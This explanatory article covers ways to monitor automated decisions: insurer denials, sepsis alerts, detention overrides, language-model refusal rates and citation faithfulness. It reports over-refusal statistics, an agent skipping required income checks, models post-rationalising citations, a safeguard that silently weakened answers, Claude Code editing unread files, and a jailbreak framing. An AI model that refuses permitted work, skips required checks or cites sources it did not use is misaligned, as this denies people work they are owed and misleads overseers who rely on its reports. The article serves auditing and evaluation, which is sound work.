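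It is less clear whether software caused the rise. According to the April 2021 minutes of a UnitedHealthcare committee, tests of a model for sorting requests had led to faster reviews and more denials, and the extra denials came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. That year the company also moved post-acute care to naviHealth, a subsidiary with an algorithm that predicts patients' needs. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that this algorithm did not decide admissions and that only people could issue final denials. The timing suggests a link with automation, but denials had already started to rise in 2020, before either change, and the evidence does not separate the effect of the software from that of company policy.

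Humana's denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, and the change seems to have come from people. It followed training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and gave reviewers ways to justify denials. The subcommittee had no evidence of how far Humana used automation to deny requests. Part of the rise was a return to earlier practice, since the company had relaxed its rules during the pandemic and its 2019 rate was already 57.3%.

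An operator should track the number of cases as well as rates, as CVS's figures show. Its post-acute denial rate rose only from about 24% to 26%, but the number of requests under review grew by 57.5%. Together, these figures imply that denials rose by about 70%, while enrolment grew by roughly 40%.

Regulators could not have seen this in the data they collected, because insurers did not have to break down denials by type of service. The subcommittee opened its inquiry in May 2023 and published the rates in October 2024, more than three years after UnitedHealthcare's sharpest increases began. In August 2024, Medicare proposed collecting service-level data. Later reports by the health department's inspector general also found problems with post-acute denials. KFF, a health policy research organisation, argues that these reports strengthen the case for collecting such data.

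### Sepsis alerts in the first weeks of COVID-19

The hospital case differs because neither the software nor any rule had changed. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) studied the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. The study applied one alert threshold across all 24 hospitals and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

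Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9%) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after, 1,363 of 6,634 (21%) did. The number of alerts rose by 43%, but the share of patients triggering one more than doubled because there were 35% fewer patients. With 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, the rate would have been 14%, so the drop in patients alone accounts for a little under half of the rise in the rate.

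Alerts increased because the mix of patients changed. Hospitals cancelled planned operations, which removed many of the healthier people from the wards, and COVID-19 brought in others who were very ill. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their study doesn't show whether the extra alerts were correct. There may also have been concept drift. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. An alert rate could reveal the influx of feverish patients, but not this change in what fever indicated.

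Nurses at the University of Michigan were the first to notice the problem. They reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. A weekly count might have given an earlier warning. Across the 24 hospitals, the alert rate had stayed at 9% or 10% for the eight weeks before the first cases, then rose to 11% one week after them and 15% after two weeks. These figures are averages, though, and rates at smaller hospitals moved in different directions, so the change may have been harder to see at any one hospital.

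### Medicare's pilot in 2026

WISeR's approval rates are hard to interpret, partly because they have no baseline. Traditional Medicare had largely avoided prior authorisation, so nobody can compare this year's refusals with last year's (CBS News, *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, 2026).

In Texas, the contractor approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (Medicare Policy Initiative, 2026) takes these figures from the Washington Post and notes that approval rates in Medicare Advantage often exceed 90%, though for a different mix of services. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, from an advocacy group, reports that one contractor in Washington State approved 47% of the requests it decided up to March 30. This is consistent with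 records that the digital rights group EFF (2026) obtained by suing the government, which show that Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months.

A high approval rate could also have indicated a problem. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, Ohio's contractor, told Medicare that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. An approval rate of 100% would then have meant only that requests were not being screened.

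The refusals exist only because of the new requirement, which is a policy choice. It is unknown how many come from the AI, from faulty portals or from the contractors' clinicians. Medicare pays contractors for requests they refuse, which gives them a reason to be strict, although CMS withholds payment for refusals overturned on appeal. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that within three months of the launch, the agency had asked at least four of the six contractors for information or a plan to correct problems, including delays and technical failures.

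Approval rates also leave out requests that doctors never make. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared the pilot states with the rest of the country from January to June. Use of epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% relative to the earlier level, and use of the other targeted services fell by 19.5%. The researchers could not say whether patients had needed the care they didn't get. If doctors stop sending requests they expect to be denied, the approval rate will rise while fewer patients get treatment, so the rate should be reported alongside the number of requests.

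In a June letter, members of Congress asked for the shares of prior authorization requests that contractors affirmed, refused and dismissed in each state, along with appeal rates (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026). They wrote that Medicare had not released comprehensive data, according to Becker's, which quotes the letter in *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

### Overrides and appeals

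The override rate is the share of the system's decisions that are reversed on review or appeal. It can help show whether a change in approvals is for the worse. If the loan agent's approvals jump and staff start to reverse more of them, the new approvals are probably mistakes. If staff reverse no more than before, either the new approvals are sound or staff are not checking them closely.

Operators should calculate the override rate separately for approvals and refusals, because a combined rate can fall when a tool becomes harsher. Government figures that Vice reported show that ICE officers overrode nearly 22% of the detention tool's decisions in its first year and 7.6% after ICE edited it in 2014. The drop may not mean that the tool improved, because Hausman found that officers rejected well over half of its recommendations to release and almost none of its recommendations to detain. Suppose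 a tool recommends release in 10 of 100 cases, and officers reject six of those and accept every recommendation to detain. The override rate is 6%. If the tool stops recommending release and officers still accept every recommendation to detain, the rate falls to zero.

The Texas reversal rate also depends on the denominator. Physician review raised approvals from 62% to 84%, reversing about 22% of all first decisions, or about 58% of refusals.

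Appeals are a weaker signal because people don't appeal when they are given a loan. When the income tool failed, the agent wrongly approved applicants, so the lender would have seen the same number of appeals or fewer.

Few people appeal refusals, and those who do are not typical. A 2018 inspector general's report, cited by Becker's, found that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients or doctors appealed. The inspector general later examined a sample of denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests should have been approved under Medicare's rules. The years differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people mostly appeal when they have a strong case. KFF points out that insurers may also reverse a denial to avoid a review by an independent body, since losing there can hurt the plan's public quality rating.

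An insurer could also lower its reversal rate without making fairer decisions. In December 2022 and January 2023, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify denials that patients were likely to appeal. The subcommittee does not show that the company built such a system. If the company had corrected only those denials, appeals would have succeeded less often, but patients unlikely to appeal would have fared no better.

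### Reviewers who approve by habit

A low override rate means little if reviewers accept whatever the system proposes. TechTarget reports that critics of WISeR make this argument about its requirement that a clinician confirm every refusal. ICE gave a similar assurance in 2018, about a year after it removed the release recommendation, when its spokesman said staff could still override the tool, according to a news report quoted in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

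The detention data allow a test of that assurance, because the tool's advice changed overnight while the cases stayed the same. If officers were judging each case for themselves, they should have rejected far more recommendations to detain after June 5, 2017, since many now concerned people whom the tool would previously have recommended releasing. Hausman found that they rejected only slightly more. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release. The 2025 paper measures older behaviour at a single agency.

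It also doesn't prove that the officers had stopped paying attention. They answer to superiors who had just changed the policy, and Hausman suggests that the pattern may reflect their lack of independence. Judges, who are more independent, depart from risk assessments far more often. In one study he cites, judges went against 57% of recommendations to divert defendants from the usual process. An operator who sees few overrides therefore has to check both whether reviewers are paying attention and whether they feel free to disagree.

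American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 US bank professionals, in which 34% chose reviewers' deference to AI as the greatest human risk to their safety arrangements. This was the most common answer, but the survey measured opinion, not how often reviewers actually defer. The article also describes a way to test this by putting known errors into the system's output and counting how many the reviewers catch.

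The catch rate makes a low override rate usable. If reviewers rarely reverse correct decisions, then:

error rate ≈ override rate / catch rate

Suppose the lender's staff review 1,000 of the loan agent's decisions and reverse 10, an override rate of 1%. The lender then mixes in 50 decisions it knows to be wrong, and the staff catch 10 of them, or 20%. Dividing 1% by 20% gives an estimated error rate of 5%, or about 50 wrong decisions in the original 1,000. With only 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 11% and 33%, which puts the number of wrong decisions between about 30 and 90. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, the estimate will be too low.

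A law-firm commentary on Mondaq recommends drawing random cases outside the normal review queue, so that reviewers cannot predict which decisions will get close attention. The lender could also hide the agent's answer from those reviewers until they had made their own decision, so that they could not approve it by habit. The lender could then use their disagreements with the agent to measure its errors, and the result would depend much less on how alert staff are in the daily queue.

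## Refusal rates in language models

A language model can refuse to process a case instead of deciding it. Suppose a pest-control firm applies for a loan and lists the poisons it stores, and the model behind the loan agent refuses to continue. The firm hasn't failed a credit check, but it will get a denial letter if the lender's software treats everything except an approval as a denial. The lender therefore needs to count refusals separately from denials.

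### What counts as a refusal

Outright refusals are the easiest to recognise, but a model can also leave out the important part of an answer or do a narrower task than the user asked for. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) put 141 questions about protein design to 19 models and sorted the replies into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and replies with no usable content. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of replies, or 47.3% when partial compliance and unusable replies were included.

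A safety filter can also refuse a request before the model writes anything. These filters are usually classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous topics in a request or a reply. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from public tests to six models. The provider's filter stopped 794 of the prompts meant for Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 790. An operator who recorded only total refusals could not tell whether a change in that total came from the filter or the model.

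Finally, a provider can send a request to a weaker model instead of the one the customer chose. The user still gets a reply, and the log may show no refusal.

### How the counting method changes the rate

The simplest way to detect refusals is to search replies for stock phrases. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an expression such as "sorry" or "I can't assist". This method would wrongly count a bank assistant's reply of "Sorry to hear you lost your job, here is how to pause your payments" as a refusal, and would miss a refusal worded as "I'd rather leave that to a lawyer".

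A trained model can recognise refusals even when their wording varies. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) uses a model that turns sentences into numbers reflecting their meaning, and counts a reply as a refusal when its opening is close enough in meaning to a standard refusal template. The method uses only the opening, so an apology followed by a full answer still counts as a refusal.

A second language model can also judge the whole reply against written definitions. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses one judge, which classifies each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Jordan used two judges from different companies, neither of which had made the model under test, and counted a refusal only when both agreed.

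The method used to measure refusals can change the comparison between models. In Jordan's data, phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against 20.9% from the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, which tends to refuse in a conversational tone, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore looks almost five times as likely to refuse as Opus 5 under phrase matching, but less than twice as likely under the judges.

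Judges make mistakes too. Jordan compared the two judges' labels with a person's on 100 replies, most of them chosen because they were hard to classify. The judges agreed with each other on 89 replies, and on 81 of those (91%) they also agreed with the person. In seven of the other eight, they labelled the reply a refusal when the person had labelled it an answer.

Phrase matching did much better in a test by Weidener and colleagues, where it agreed with a panel of three judges on 97.3% of 150 replies. It missed four hedged refusals and raised no false alarms. Many of the refusals in that benchmark seem to follow a few standard templates, which are easy to match, so the result may not hold for an assistant whose refusals vary more in wording.

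A single refusal is also weak evidence, because replies vary from run to run. Jordan took harmless prompts that a model had refused and sent each one to the same model four more times. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of those prompts got a mix of answers and refusals. The share rose to between 22% and 35% under a looser rule for replies on which the judges disagreed.

### Two kinds of error

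A model can refuse a request it should carry out, or carry out one it should refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure these separately. The over-refusal rate, *o*, is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The harmful compliance rate, *c*, is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, and the model either refuses a request or carries it out, then:

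refusal rate = (1 − h) × o + h × (1 − c)

Like the approval rate, the overall refusal rate can stay the same while an assistant refuses more harmless requests and answers more harmful ones. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| Invented assistant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused (of 900) | 18 (2%) | 48 (5.3%) |
| Harmful requests refused (of 100) | 90 (90%) | 60 (60%) |
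| Harmful requests carried out | 10 (10%) | 40 (40%) |
| Overall refusal rate | 10.8% | 10.8% |

The assistant now carries out four times as many harmful requests and refuses 30 more harmless ones. Harmless requests are nine times as common here, so if over-refusal rises by one percentage point and harmful compliance rises by nine, the overall refusal rate stays the same.

Real models combine the two errors in different ways. Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation between the rates of the two errors (r = −0.032).

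| Model, on the OR-Bench test | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refuses far more often than the other models and still gives unsafe answers to more than a tenth of harmful requests. The over-refusal figures barely changed when a different judge labelled the replies, but the harmful compliance figures varied substantially, so the over-refusal figures are more reliable.

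The same split helps to interpret a change over time. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall refusal rate in RefusalBench rose from 75.0% to 90.9%. Both versions refused every question about the most dangerous toxins and pathogens, as well as all 15 prompts in a separate set that any model should refuse. The increase therefore came from less dangerous questions, and it was largest for benign questions about human proteins, where the refusal rate rose from 33.3% to 76.6%. Weidener and colleagues subtract this benign rate from the rate for the most dangerous group, and the difference fell from 0.667 to 0.234. This score is imperfect because even the questions in the dangerous group describe legitimate research, and a model might be right to answer some of them.

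### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that refusals can shift between model versions. The researchers compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same inputs. One test used 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly. The researchers labelled every reply by hand because they considered automatic labelling too difficult.

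| Share answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5, sensitive questions | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-4, sensitive questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, sensitive questions with a jailbreak | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4, opinion survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |

A jailbreak is wording meant to get round a model's safety training, in this case a story that asks the model to play an amoral chatbot. GPT-4 became much better at resisting it. GPT-3.5 appeared to refuse slightly fewer questions when they were asked without the jailbreak, but the difference is only six questions and may be little more than chance.

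The opinion survey used 1,506 questions from public polls, such as whether the United States will become less important in the world. In June, GPT-4 mostly replied that it had no personal opinions. Within three months, it had become more likely to refuse both questions it should refuse and questions that many users would consider harmless. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably added a stronger safety layer, but they could not inspect the system to check.

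GPT-4 also changed how it refused. In March it gave a paragraph of reasons, and by June it often wrote one short apology. This would have skewed a phrase matcher's count of refusals. In another test, the researchers told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when answering the sensitive questions. It followed that instruction in 74% of replies in March and 19% in June. A matcher searching for those words would have found them in 26% of replies in March and 81% in June, a rise of 55 percentage points. In the test without that instruction, hand-labelled refusals rose by only 16 points, from 79% to 95%.

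Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour and gave no evidence of lost capability, although many readers took it as proof that the model was getting worse. Developers regularly adjust how a model responds, which can stop it from displaying an ability it still has. Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models had improved or declined.

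Their main example was a test of whether a number is prime. The first version of the study used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would get full marks. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. Chen and colleagues later included composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. However, their composites included numbers with small factors, which are easy to recognise as composite and which Narayanan and Kapoor had left out. The March model may therefore have spotted easy composites without being able to test for primes in general.

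These objections concerned the mathematics and coding tests and did not apply to the refusal counts. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model's abilities stay the same. The fall in response rate from 97.6% to 22.1% would have been a serious failure for someone who had built a survey tool on GPT-4, whatever the cause.

### Newer tests and system cards

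Models have since become much better at the early over-refusal tests. The six models in Jordan's study refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the questions in XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that sound dangerous. XSTest can still reveal a sudden rise in refusals, but it barely distinguishes between good models. The same six models refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set.

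Developers also report refusals in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports very low over-refusal on topics such as user wellbeing and bias. The model's safeguards cover other topics, mainly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and Anthropic warned in its launch announcement on June 9, 2026, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. An operator in biology could therefore see many refusals even though the model scored very well on over-refusal.

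### Hand-overs to a weaker model

Fable 5 is also the clearest example of why hand-overs should be counted separately. When its filters flagged a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic said it would tell users each time. Anthropic said hand-overs affected under 5% of sessions, but the rate depends heavily on the work. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis saw hand-overs on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, and included the weaker model's answers in Fable 5's score. Another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one including those answers and one counting every refusal as a failure.

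In products that customers build on Fable 5, requests stopped by its filters go to an older model only if the customer turns hand-overs on. Suppose the filters stop 50 of every 1,000 requests. With hand-overs off, the refusal rate is at least 5%. If the customer turns them on and the older model answers all 50, the refusal rate falls by 5 percentage points, even though the filters stop as many requests as before.

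The log records these events, but they are easy to miscount. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* explains that a filter's refusal arrives as a successful response with "refusal" as the reason for stopping, so it does not appear among server errors. After a hand-over, the response names the model that answered and includes a marker where the models switched. For about an hour, later turns in that conversation can go straight to the older model, and these carry no marker because no model declined them. If a hand-over happens on the second of ten turns, the log could contain one marker and nine answers from the older model. Counting answers by the model that wrote them would include all nine.

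When the service is busy, the older model used as a backup can also reach its usage limit, and the customer then gets the original refusal instead of a hand-over. A rise in refusals might therefore mean only that the backup model is overloaded.

Customers would have found it almost impossible to count how often Fable 5 applied one early safeguard, which covered requests that could help others build the most advanced language models. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarised the original system card, the safeguard weakened Fable 5's help without notifying the user or handing the request to another model, in an estimated 0.03% of traffic. The changelog of Anthropic's system card shows that by June 11 the company had changed the safeguard to hand these requests to an Opus model instead.

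### What a jump or fall usually points to

A provider update tends to change many refusals in the same direction. When Weidener and colleagues compared matching runs of Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the newer version refused in 112 cases where the older one had answered, and answered in one case where the older one had refused. Random variation would have produced similar numbers of changes in each direction.

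Editing the system prompt can have an even larger effect. The same researchers tried four alternative wordings on five models. The refusal rates of the two Anthropic models moved by at most 6.7 percentage points, and those of the other three by 26.7 to 86.7. Some edits also trigger filters. Anthropic's filters can refuse requests for a model's full internal reasoning, and a "reasoning" field in the required output can count as such a request. If the lender's compliance staff added this field to the loan agent's instructions to help explain its decisions, the agent could start refusing to process ordinary applications. The refusal category in the log would point to the new field.

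If the filter's refusals change while the model's own refusals stay level, the provider has probably retuned the filter. Anthropic has adjusted Fable 5's safeguards since launch. It reported that Fable 5.1, a later version, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at first, though its filters were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. A customer that moved to Fable 5.1 could see refusals fall without changing anything else in its product.

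New users can change the refusal rate even when the system stays the same. If the share of harmful requests in the invented assistant's traffic doubled to 20%, its original refusal rate would rise from 10.8% to 19.6% with no change in either kind of error. Harmless requests can also raise the rate. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts overall but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people, so an assistant that gained users at a Jewish community organisation might refuse more often. Repeating a fixed probe set can help separate this cause from the others, because its requests stay the same when the users change.

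## Whether decisions still rest on evidence

An agent can decide a case and give plausible reasons without consulting the records the decision should rest on. Counting citations takes the least effort but is the weakest way to detect this. An operator can also confirm that required checks took place or compare each citation with its claim. Changing a record to see whether the decision changes takes the most effort.

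### Citations and completed checks

Suppose the loan agent writes a short note on every decision and cites its sources. A program can count the notes with at least one citation. A sudden drop might reveal that an edited prompt had stopped the agent from citing sources. But a citation of any document qualifies, so when the income tool failed, a note that cited only the application form would still have been counted.

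The share of required checks that the agent performed is a more useful measure. The lender lists the checks required under its rules for each type of application and searches the traces for them. A check should count only if the tool returned a usable result, because calls to broken tools also appear in the traces.

| Invented loan agent | Before | During the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with at least one citation | 99% (396) | 99% (396) |
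| Cases where the agent called the income tool | 100% (400) | 100% (400) |
| Cases with a usable income result | 95% (380) | 72% (288) |
| Approvals without a usable income result | 5% (12 of 248) | 36% (101 of 280) |

The last row assumes, as before, that the affected applicants were typical. Unverified cases rose from 5% to 28% of all decisions. Their share of approvals was higher, at 36%, because the agent approved about 90% of the applicants it hadn't verified. The figure for approvals is more worrying, because a missing income check does no harm if the lender would refuse the applicant anyway for missed payments.

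When the rules require several checks, a low failure rate on each can still leave many decisions missing at least one. If an agent completes each of four checks in 95% of cases and the failures are independent, only 81% of decisions have all four. The lender can report that combined share alongside the rate for each check, to show which checks the agent misses most often.

All these counts can establish is that the agent obtained a record. It may still have ignored it.

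### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of claims that have a supporting citation. Suppose one of the loan agent's notes makes five claims:

| Claim in the note | Document cited | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $4,000 a month | Credit report | No, the report has no income figure |
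| Same employer since 2021 | Employer's letter | Yes |
| Pays $300 a month on debts | Credit report | Yes |
| No missed payments | Credit report | Yes |
| Loan is within the lender's limit | None | No |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. The lender needs both figures, since a note with one good citation and four unsupported claims would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

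Trivial citations can inflate the scores. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The model cited three documents for the title, which was already in the question, and none for its answer of three months. The loan agent could similarly cite the application form for the applicant's name. The lender can avoid this by scoring only claims that are relevant under its rules, such as those about income and debts.

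Researchers often use a classifier to judge whether a document implies a claim, though simple code can compare an income figure with a payslip. Neither method checks that the document itself is correct. If the document index still holds last year's lending rules, the agent can cite them accurately and still make the wrong decision.

### Changing the record

The lender can test whether a decision depends on a document by rerunning the case with the document altered or removed. Suppose staff edit the prompt to make the agent faster, and it starts relying on the income that applicants type into the form, though it still fetches and cites the verified income record. Most applicants state their income correctly, so the record usually supports the claim, and the check rate, precision and recall all look normal.

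The lender picks 100 approved applications that its rules would refuse if the applicant earned half as much. In a copy of the system that cannot issue loans, it reruns each application once unchanged and once with the verified income halved. Then:

effect of the record = share of decisions that change when the record is altered − share that change when it is not

The second term allows for normal variation between runs. Before the prompt edit, the agent withholds approval in 4% of the unchanged reruns and 90% of the altered ones, an effect of 86 percentage points. After the edit, the figures are 4% and 31%, and the effect drops to 27 points.

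Removing the income record tests whether the agent detects that it is missing. An agent might refer to staff every application that lacks a record and still ignore the amount in the records it receives. The broken income tool was in effect an accidental removal test, which the agent failed by approving nearly everyone whose record was missing.

The agent may reasonably leave its decision unchanged if a bank statement in the file shows the same salary. The lender therefore has to alter both documents to test whether the decision depends on the salary evidence.

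### Correct citations that the model did not use

A language model may answer from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. For example, it can state that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cite a page that confirms this without having relied on the page. The answer and citation would look the same if the model had used the page. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the belief that cited documents influenced an answer as "a critical, unverified assumption".

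At the lender, this could stay hidden until a rule changed. Suppose the agent learned in training that borrowers' debt payments should stay below 40% of income, and the lender's rules set the same limit. The agent cites the rules correctly but applies the limit from memory. If the lender lowers its limit to 35%, the agent may keep approving borrowers whose payments are 38% of income.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on it. They tested Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from documents, on real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer. The model first answered each question from five passages. The researchers then copied a short phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage it had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question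 again.

A bare phrase adds no information, so a model that cites passages for their content should ignore it. Adding the phrase to a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited led the model to cite that passage for the phrase in 57% of cases. The rate was 55% for passages it had cited for something else and 12% for random passages.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the article was still available.

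| Question set | Claims tested | Citations that moved to the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 433 | 14.8% |
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 319 | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 864 | 2.9% |

These rates are far below 57%, but the studies used different models and counted differently. Wallat and colleagues left out runs in which the phrase did not reappear in the new answer. The rates also vary between question sets, so an operator can't assume that a model's published rate will hold for the operator's own documents.

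Khan and Bhuyan also ran the same test without the planted words as a control. They looked at passages that the model had already cited for a different claim and counted how often the new answer cited them anywhere. The rate was 79% to 90% with the planted words, which looks alarming, but it was 100% without them, so the planted words don't explain the high rate. The lender's alteration test needs its unchanged reruns for the same reason.

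Some of these citations may have moved simply because the model was following the instruction to answer from the passages, and the cartoon summary now contained the words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this and did not check individual cases by hand. Both studies also measure where the citation goes, which is a less direct test than checking whether the answer changes when the facts in the document change.

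Training a model to answer correctly does not seem to make its citations more reliable. Khan and Bhuyan tested three more models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None moved its citations detectably less often than the original, and the test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. One did slightly worse on web text. So a lender that upgrades to a more accurate model shouldn't assume that the new model's citations are more reliable.

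### The skipped income check

*Agentic AI systems don’t fail suddenly — they drift over time*, a contributor's article published by CIO.com in February 2026, describes a credit agent that began to skip a required check. The agent gathered information on applicants, ran verification steps and recommended a decision, which a human reviewer could accept or override. At first it consistently verified income before making a recommendation. The team then adjusted the prompts, added a tool for a rare type of case, upgraded the model and changed how the agent retried failed steps.

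The contributor compared repeated runs on similar inputs and found that the agent skipped the income check in roughly 20% to 30% of cases. It also reached its conclusions faster and with less supporting evidence. Reviewers often agreed with its recommendations, and no single run produced an obvious error.

The system was a pilot rather than a staged demonstration, but it did not approve loans on its own, and the contributor reports no incident. The account omits the lender's name, the number of runs and whether the repeated runs used real applications. Readers also cannot tell from it which of the four changes caused the shift. It is a credible example of how a required check can lapse, but it doesn't show how often this happens in live lending.

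The reviewers still agree with the loan agent because its errors are few and hard to spot. Suppose the agent skips the income check for 100 of its 400 daily applicants, and 5% of applicants overstate their income by enough to affect the decision. About five recommendations a day are then wrong. A reviewer who reads the same file, which has no income record, has no good way to find those five, so the override rate barely changes.

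The trace would show no call to the income tool if the agent skipped the check, and a call with an empty result if the tool was broken. The lender should count these cases separately, because a missing call suggests a problem with the agent or its instructions, while an empty result suggests a problem with the tool.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The most detailed public record of falling evidence use concerns Anthropic's Claude Code. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, complained publicly that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering. Her evidence came from the logs of a collaborator, Ben Vanik, who published the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude wrote the analysis, which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

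Its main measure is the number of file reads per edit. Before changing code, a careful programmer reads the file, other files that depend on it and the tests. Claude Code makes a tool call each time it opens or edits a file, so both can be counted from the log.

| Vanik's logs | Jan 30 – Feb 12 | Feb 13 – Mar 7 | Mar 8 – 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
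| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The share of edits to unread files is the clearest of the three measures. Reads per edit can fall because the agent reads less or because it edits more, and here both happened. Reads fell from 46.5% of tool calls to 31.0%, while edits rose from 7.1% to 15.4%. If edits had stayed at 7.1%, the ratio would have fallen only to about 4.4, instead of about 2.0.

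The other headline figure comes from a stop hook, a command that Anthropic lets users attach to run automatically whenever Claude is about to stop working. Vanik's hook searched Claude's last message for more than 30 phrases, such as "should I continue" and "good stopping point", and made Claude carry on if it found one. The hook measures giving up early or avoiding responsibility more than evidence use. It fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8, about 10 a day, and never before that date.

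That zero is a poor baseline because the hook may not have existed during the good period. Vanik wrote it because Claude had started to behave this way, and he added each phrase after a specific incident. He could have checked the baseline by searching the stored messages from early February for the same phrases. The totals also disagree, since the daily counts add up to 176 and the categories to 149. Still, interruptions, adjusted for the amount of work, rose more than sixfold.

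The workload also changed. Vanik's analysis records that he went from one to three simultaneous sessions in February to five to ten or more in early March, across ten projects, although PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo as describing "a very consistent, high complexity work environment". The figures for unread edits imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and 14,400 in the second, or roughly seven times as many per day. Some of the new work may have needed less reading. The good period is also short and unsteady, with 21.8 reads per edit in its first few days and 6.3 in the following week. Claude had deleted most of the January logs that could have extended it.

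### Hidden reasoning

The analysis also estimated how much Claude reasoned before it acted, which Anthropic disputed. Between March 5 and March 12, the reasoning text gradually disappeared from Vanik's stored logs, and the analysis linked this to the decline in quality. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on April 6 and copied his answer to Hacker News as bcherny. He said the change hid the reasoning from the interface without reducing it. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, he added that someone who analysed local logs would find no reasoning there even though the model was still producing it.

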